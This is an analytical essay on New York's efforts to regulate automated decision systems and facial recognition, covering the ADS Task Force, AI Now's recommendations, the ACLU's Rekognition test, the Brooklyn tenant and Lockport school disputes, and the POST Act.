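The report argued that the fire department should stop deciding where to put its crews based on response times calculated by a model, and use records of damage and injuries instead. It also argued that the police department should publish an inventory of its systems and refuse contracts that prevent audits.

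The contributors were open to some uses of automation, and asked the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice to study whether an ADS could help address misconduct by police, corrections officers and prosecutors. They wanted the city's budget office to make agencies explain why they preferred an ADS to spending on services. Some research, for example, had linked additional child support income to lower rates of child maltreatment. They also wanted more scrutiny of cheap systems, because many cost less than $100,000, the threshold above which city rules required a review before purchase.

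Other governments could learn the most from the report's advice about investigatory power. The report argued that a future task force should be able to obtain information about every system, without special exemptions, and then choose a representative sample to study. It also called for money to hire experts and to pay community members, including for childcare during evening meetings. Local Law 49 had provided neither these powers nor this funding.

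The report also warned advocates against reinforcing the status quo through compromise. Richardson's praise for the amended bill in 2017 shows how hard that advice is to follow. Accepting a task force got the subject onto the city's agenda but gave up the list of systems that advocates spent the next two years requesting.

### After the Task Force

The Brennan Center for Justice later concluded that the Task Force "fell short of its mandate". The center had contributed to the shadow report, so its agreement with the report isn't independent support. Richardson's group had also asked for an independent body that could take action against agencies, but the new algorithms officer worked within the mayor's administration.

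On November 26, 2019, a week after the official report, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report annually on their automated systems. NYCLU (2020) gave it "qualified support" as a first step. The Council enacted it as Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires annual reports on agencies' algorithmic tools. About four years after dropping a disclosure requirement in December 2017, the city had adopted a version of it, though reporting that a tool exists discloses much less than publishing its code or letting the public test it.

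According to her CV, Richardson has been Senior Advisor for Technology and Innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office since March 2026. That office appointed the Task Force and supplied two of its three chairs.

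## Facial recognition and protections for workers and communities

Facial recognition software identifies a person, or verifies who they are, from an image of their face. In AI Now's second recommendation of 2018, Whittaker and colleagues called for national laws to regulate it, with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. They argued that public notice wasn't enough and that consent should have to meet a high threshold. They also said communities should have a right to reject the technology, whether a government or a private company wanted to use it.

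The high threshold makes sense because people can't easily change or hide their faces. Someone who has to pass a camera to get home has little choice, even if there is a sign at the entrance. The right to reject is less clear because Whittaker and colleagues didn't specify who counts as the community or how it would decide. The residents of one building, a city's voters and a school board could easily disagree.

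### From regulation to a moratorium

The body of the 2018 report went further than the numbered recommendation. It opposed links between private and government databases and argued that policymakers shouldn't fund or extend these systems in public spaces. It also cited two scholars and an ACLU official who wanted an outright ban, but it didn't call for one itself.

In 2019 Crawford and colleagues called on governments and businesses to halt the use of facial recognition in sensitive settings, including policing, education and employment, until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. They also wanted regulators to ban the use of affect recognition (software that is supposed to read emotion, personality or intention from a face) in important decisions, such as hiring, insurance pricing and the assessment of patients' pain. They wanted companies to stop deploying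 it in the meantime.

The proposed moratorium on facial recognition could end once lawmakers had written adequate rules, while the proposed ban on affect recognition had no such condition. But the moratorium proposal didn't define "adequate", so a regulator could have kept the moratorium in place indefinitely.

AI Now may have made the change partly because calling for "regulation" no longer distinguished it from the industry. Biometric Update's *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition* noted that the 2018 report appeared days after Microsoft's latest call for regulation. A company can support rules that let it keep selling its product, but a moratorium would not allow that.

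### The case against affect recognition

Whittaker and colleagues traced affect recognition to the psychologist Paul Ekman. He held that emotions fall into a few basic categories, such as anger, fear and happiness, that are the same in every culture and show reliably on people's faces. AI researchers took this theory as fact and built software to sort faces into these categories. If the theory is wrong, a system could label every face consistently and still misjudge what people feel.

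The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues argue that these rigid categories can no longer be defended. Context and culture influence expressions more than Ekman believed. A student who frowns at a screen might be angry or concentrating.

Testers can count facial recognition errors because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Affect recognition is harder to check because there is often no independent record of what someone felt, and better engineering won't supply one.

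Whittaker and colleagues also compared the technology to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of judging character from facial features. They were inconsistent about how settled the science was, writing "debunked pseudoscience" in their summary but describing the foundations as controversial among psychologists in the main text. The weaker claim is enough to support the 2019 recommendation, because a disputed measure is a poor basis for deciding who gets a job.

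One of their examples was the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, which considered using webcams and Microsoft's software to tell teachers how students felt during class. They found no evidence that students in the pilot knew about it. A student probably also had no way to contest a finding that she was bored.

The closest law to the 2019 demand is the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. The prohibition doesn't cover insurance pricing.

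### The Rekognition test

Much of the 2018 report's evidence on racial bias came from an ACLU test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. Snow (2018) described the test in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. In the test, which cost $12.33, the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

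Whittaker and colleagues reported an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members of Congress and only 5% for white members. Both rates are wrong. According to Snow, nearly 40% of the *false matches* were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. The 5% is probably the error rate for all members, since 28 of 535, or 5.2%, were falsely matched. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* also gives an overall rate of just over 5%.

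Snow's figures allow a rough calculation of the rates the report should have given:

- People of color held about 107 of the 535 seats, and nearly 40% of 28 false matches is about 11. Their error rate was therefore around 10%.
- The other 17 false matches were spread over about 428 white members, for an error rate of around 4%.

Members of color were thus about two and a half times as likely to get a false match, rather than the eight times that the report's figures implied. The disparity is still large, but with only 28 false matches, a few more or fewer in either group would change the ratio considerably.

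Amazon objected to the ACLU's settings. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and returns those above a threshold. The ACLU had left the threshold at the default of 80%, while Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95%. The company later ran its own test at 99% against a much larger collection of faces and reported no false matches.

This is a good reason not to treat the ACLU's result as the error rate of a careful police department. A higher threshold removes many false matches, though it also misses some true ones. But Amazon chose the default, and a department can keep it despite advice to raise it. The test is better evidence of what could happen without binding rules than of the software's best performance.

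Amazon also said that an unrepresentative database could skew the results. Whittaker and colleagues replied that most police databases are probably unrepresentative, given the history of racial bias in criminal justice.

### Atlantic Plaza Towers

In July 2018 the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, two rent-stabilized buildings in Brownsville, Brooklyn, asked the state housing agency for permission to install facial recognition at the entrances. Gothamist reported that he needed permission because the new system counted as a change in service. The tenants learned of the plan from the agency that autumn.

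Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application* (2019) summarizes the objection that more than 130 tenants filed on May 1, 2019. The buildings already had a guard, key fobs and round-the-clock cameras, and the landlord hadn't identified a security problem that these measures failed to solve. The agency had previously barred landlords from storing confidential personal information in key fob databases. The tenants also argued that a landlord must renew a rent-stabilized lease on the same terms, and that requiring facial recognition was a new term.

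AI Now sent a letter supporting the tenants. Richardson said research had "consistently found bias" against people who don't present as white men, and that the tenants therefore risked being locked out. According to the filing, 90% of the tenants were people of color and 80% were women. Her warning was reasonable, but the research was on facial recognition generally, and the tenants themselves described the proposed product, StoneLock, as untested.

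The tenants' complaint about surveillance applies even to a perfectly accurate system, which would have made it easier for the building manager to accuse them of breaking house rules. They said the manager was already doing this by slipping photographs under their doors, for instance when they had talked to neighbors about the application.

The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019, so the agency never had to rule on these arguments. Fabian Rogers, a tenant, called the decision a "great half step" in comments to Gothamist. By January 2020 the tenants were calling for a moratorium on all residential use, according to the AI Now Institute.

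The city's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 was weaker than that. It requires landlords to get tenants' express consent before collecting data for keyless entry systems and limits how long they can keep it. City Limits later published an opinion piece supporting a City Council bill that would ban the collection of biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the shape of a face) in residential buildings.

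### Lockport's schools

The school district in Lockport, a small city in western New York, turned on its facial recognition system despite the opposition. *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation* (Coyle and Richardson, 2020) tells the story from the opponents' side. Stefanie Coyle worked for the NYCLU and had signed one of its letters asking the state to intervene.

The money came from a $2 billion state bond act that voters approved in 2014, mainly to improve learning through technology. The act also allowed "high-tech security" projects. In 2016 Lockport proposed spending about $3.8 million on cameras, servers and software to recognize faces and objects, allegedly to prevent school shootings. The district held the required public hearing during summer break, and nobody commented. The state approved the plan in November 2017.

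Most residents first heard of the school district's facial recognition system from the local newspaper in February 2018. Jim Shultz, a parent and columnist, organized a petition that more than a hundred people signed, but the school board approved the installation contract anyway. He then urged residents to vote down the school budget until the district gave up the system, but they didn't.

That vote shows that a community's right to reject a system would be hard to apply. Residents may have disliked the cameras but wanted the rest of the budget to pass, and a vote on the cameras alone might have gone differently. The process also met the formal requirements for consultation, which supports AI Now's view that public notice isn't enough.

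Connor Hoffman, a local reporter, obtained documents showing that Black women were sixteen times as likely as white men to be misidentified by the system. Coyle and Richardson worried that this would worsen existing disparities in discipline. Black students were 12.3% of the district's enrollment in 2015–16 but received more than a quarter of its out-of-school suspensions.

The safety case was also weak. Facial recognition can only flag someone whose face is already on a list, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who wasn't listed. The object recognition might have helped more, but the authors regarded the whole system as unproven.

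The district activated the system on January 2, 2020. By then Monica Wallace, a state legislator from a neighboring district, had introduced a bill to suspend the purchase and use of biometric identification in schools while the state studied it. The Assembly passed it in 2019, but the Senate didn't take it up. In July 2020 both houses passed a longer moratorium, lasting until at least July 2022, and the governor signed it that December.

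Coyle and Richardson credit the community's persistence, and the sequence of events supports that view. Their evidence from the 2020 school board election is less convincing. Turnout was four times the five-year average, but New York held that year's school elections by mail because of the pandemic, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

In September 2023, after the state completed its study, Education Commissioner Betty Rosa prohibited New York schools from buying or using facial recognition. She let districts make their own decisions about other biometric technology. The state had roughly followed the course that Crawford and colleagues recommended, a halt followed by a study.

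### The police disclosure law

Richardson's most direct contribution to surveillance law began at the NYCLU, before she joined AI Now. Document Journal's *A closer look at New York City's landmark POST Act* (2020) calls her an architect of the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act and reports that she and her colleagues began drafting it in 2016. AI Now later supported the bill. AI Now Institute's *AI Now’s Testimony to New York City Council on Surveillance Tech* (2019) credits the December 2019 testimony to Genevieve Fried, a technology fellow.

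The bill required the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, covering its capabilities and the rules for using it. John Miller, the NYPD's deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, testified in June 2017 that disclosure would help terrorists. He later called the bill "one-stop shopping" for criminals. After a terrorist killed eight people with a truck in Manhattan that October, the bill died without a floor vote.

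Miller had a point about operational details, such as where the police were using a device on a particular day, but it is less clear why a general policy on facial recognition would be so dangerous. Sidney Thaxter, a public defender in the Bronx, told Document Journal that the technology had gone from perhaps two of his office's cases in 2016 to "popping up everywhere", especially in shoplifting cases. Terrorism investigations wouldn't show up in a public defender's caseload, but the shoplifting cases indicate that the police were using the software for much more than terrorism.

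The Council passed the POST Act 44–6 in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Mayor Bill de Blasio signed it on July 15. Richardson said the protests had changed the bill's prospects. She said the act "was never meant to be a solution" and described it as a first step in diagnosing the problem. She argued that lawmakers were more likely to produce watered-down reform if they didn't know what surveillance technology the police had.

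The law was modest, as this description suggests. It gave the public notice, which AI Now had called insufficient in 2018, but it gave nobody outside the department the power to reject a technology. Before it passed, the Brennan Center had pointed out that San Francisco, Seattle and Nashville had stronger laws.

Policing Project's *The Transparency New Yorkers Deserve* (2023) told the Council that the NYPD still wasn't complying with the POST Act after more than three years. The Council passed a package of amendments in April 2025. City audits had found that the department's reporting lacked detail and that it continued to use surveillance tools without full disclosure, according to New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025). Richardson had planned to use disclosure to identify problems before pursuing reforms, but five years after the law passed,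 the Council was still trying to get adequate disclosure.

### Workers and the cost of resistance

AI Now's labor recommendations cover both people who build AI systems and people whose employers use them. Whittaker and colleagues addressed the first group in their fifth recommendation of 2018, asking technology companies to protect conscientious objectors, employees who organize and whistleblowers who raise ethical concerns. Workers would have the right to know what they were working on and to refuse a project without retaliation.

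The recommendations followed a year of protest in which Google employees objected to the company's work on military drone surveillance, and workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their employers to end contracts with US immigration enforcement.

The right to know matters because a right to refuse is useful mainly to people who know how their work will be used. An engineer who improves a general image classifier may not know that it will end up in a drone. But the recommendation asked companies to adopt these protections themselves, so companies could also withdraw them.

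In 2019 Crawford and colleagues repeated the demand on behalf of technology workers and added one for workers in places such as Amazon's warehouses, where software can set the pace of work. They said these workers should be able to contest exploitative or invasive AI and bargain collectively over safe and predictable standards, and that companies should let them organize without retaliation. A complaint might correct one worker's score, but changing everyone's productivity target would probably take a union.

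Richardson repeated the whistleblower recommendation in her Senate testimony, but no source credits her with writing it or connects her personally with the other labor proposals. Her CV lists no publication on labor. Whittaker is a more obvious influence, since she helped organize the Google walkout of November 2018.

The ninth recommendation of 2018 is much closer to Richardson's work on lawsuits. It called for more funding for litigation, labor organizing and community participation, because the people most at risk from AI are often the least able to challenge it. The disputes in Brooklyn and Lockport both support this, since the Brooklyn tenants had legal aid lawyers, and Lockport's parents had the NYCLU and a reporter who attended every school board meeting. Communities without such help may have lost similar disputes that few people heard about.

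### Companies, police and advocates

The largest American vendors moved partway toward AI Now's position in June 2020, during the George Floyd protests. IBM announced it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police for a year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company wouldn't sell to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

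Fight for the Future's *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition “moratorium” is a public relations stunt* (2020) called on lawmakers to ban the technology instead. The companies' announcements had large gaps. Consumer Reports noted that Amazon hadn't said it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI and immigration officials. Still, the pause by three companies went further than anything Congress had done. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021.

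After the ACLU test, an Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Rekognition had helped to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. A complete ban would give up any such benefits, and AI Now's proposed moratorium on police use would have done the same while it lasted. The best response is probably a narrow exception with outside oversight, since finding a missing child doesn't require scanning everyone in a shopping district.

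The other main defense was that accuracy was improving. A federal test in 2019 found that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. According to The Crime Report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed a police ban, replied that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias. CSIS's *Facial Recognition Technology* cites a 2021 federal report that accuracy had improved dramatically.

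This weakens any case for a ban that depends on error rates, including Richardson's comment on the Brooklyn buildings. It would be a good reason to require police to buy the best algorithms and test them. But AI Now also argued that an unbiased system could still do harm, because governments could use it to track people more effectively, and greater accuracy makes that harm worse.

CSIS also argued that stopping facial recognition development would mean stopping AI development. This is a weak objection to AI Now's proposal to halt particular uses, because companies can continue to develop facial recognition while New York's schools do without it.

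The United States still had no national law of the kind Microsoft wanted when Tracol (2025) compared American and European rules in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*. Some US legislators had adopted bans or moratoriums, and others had chosen narrower regulations. In New York, schools now can't use facial recognition, landlords need consent, and the police have to disclose how they use it.
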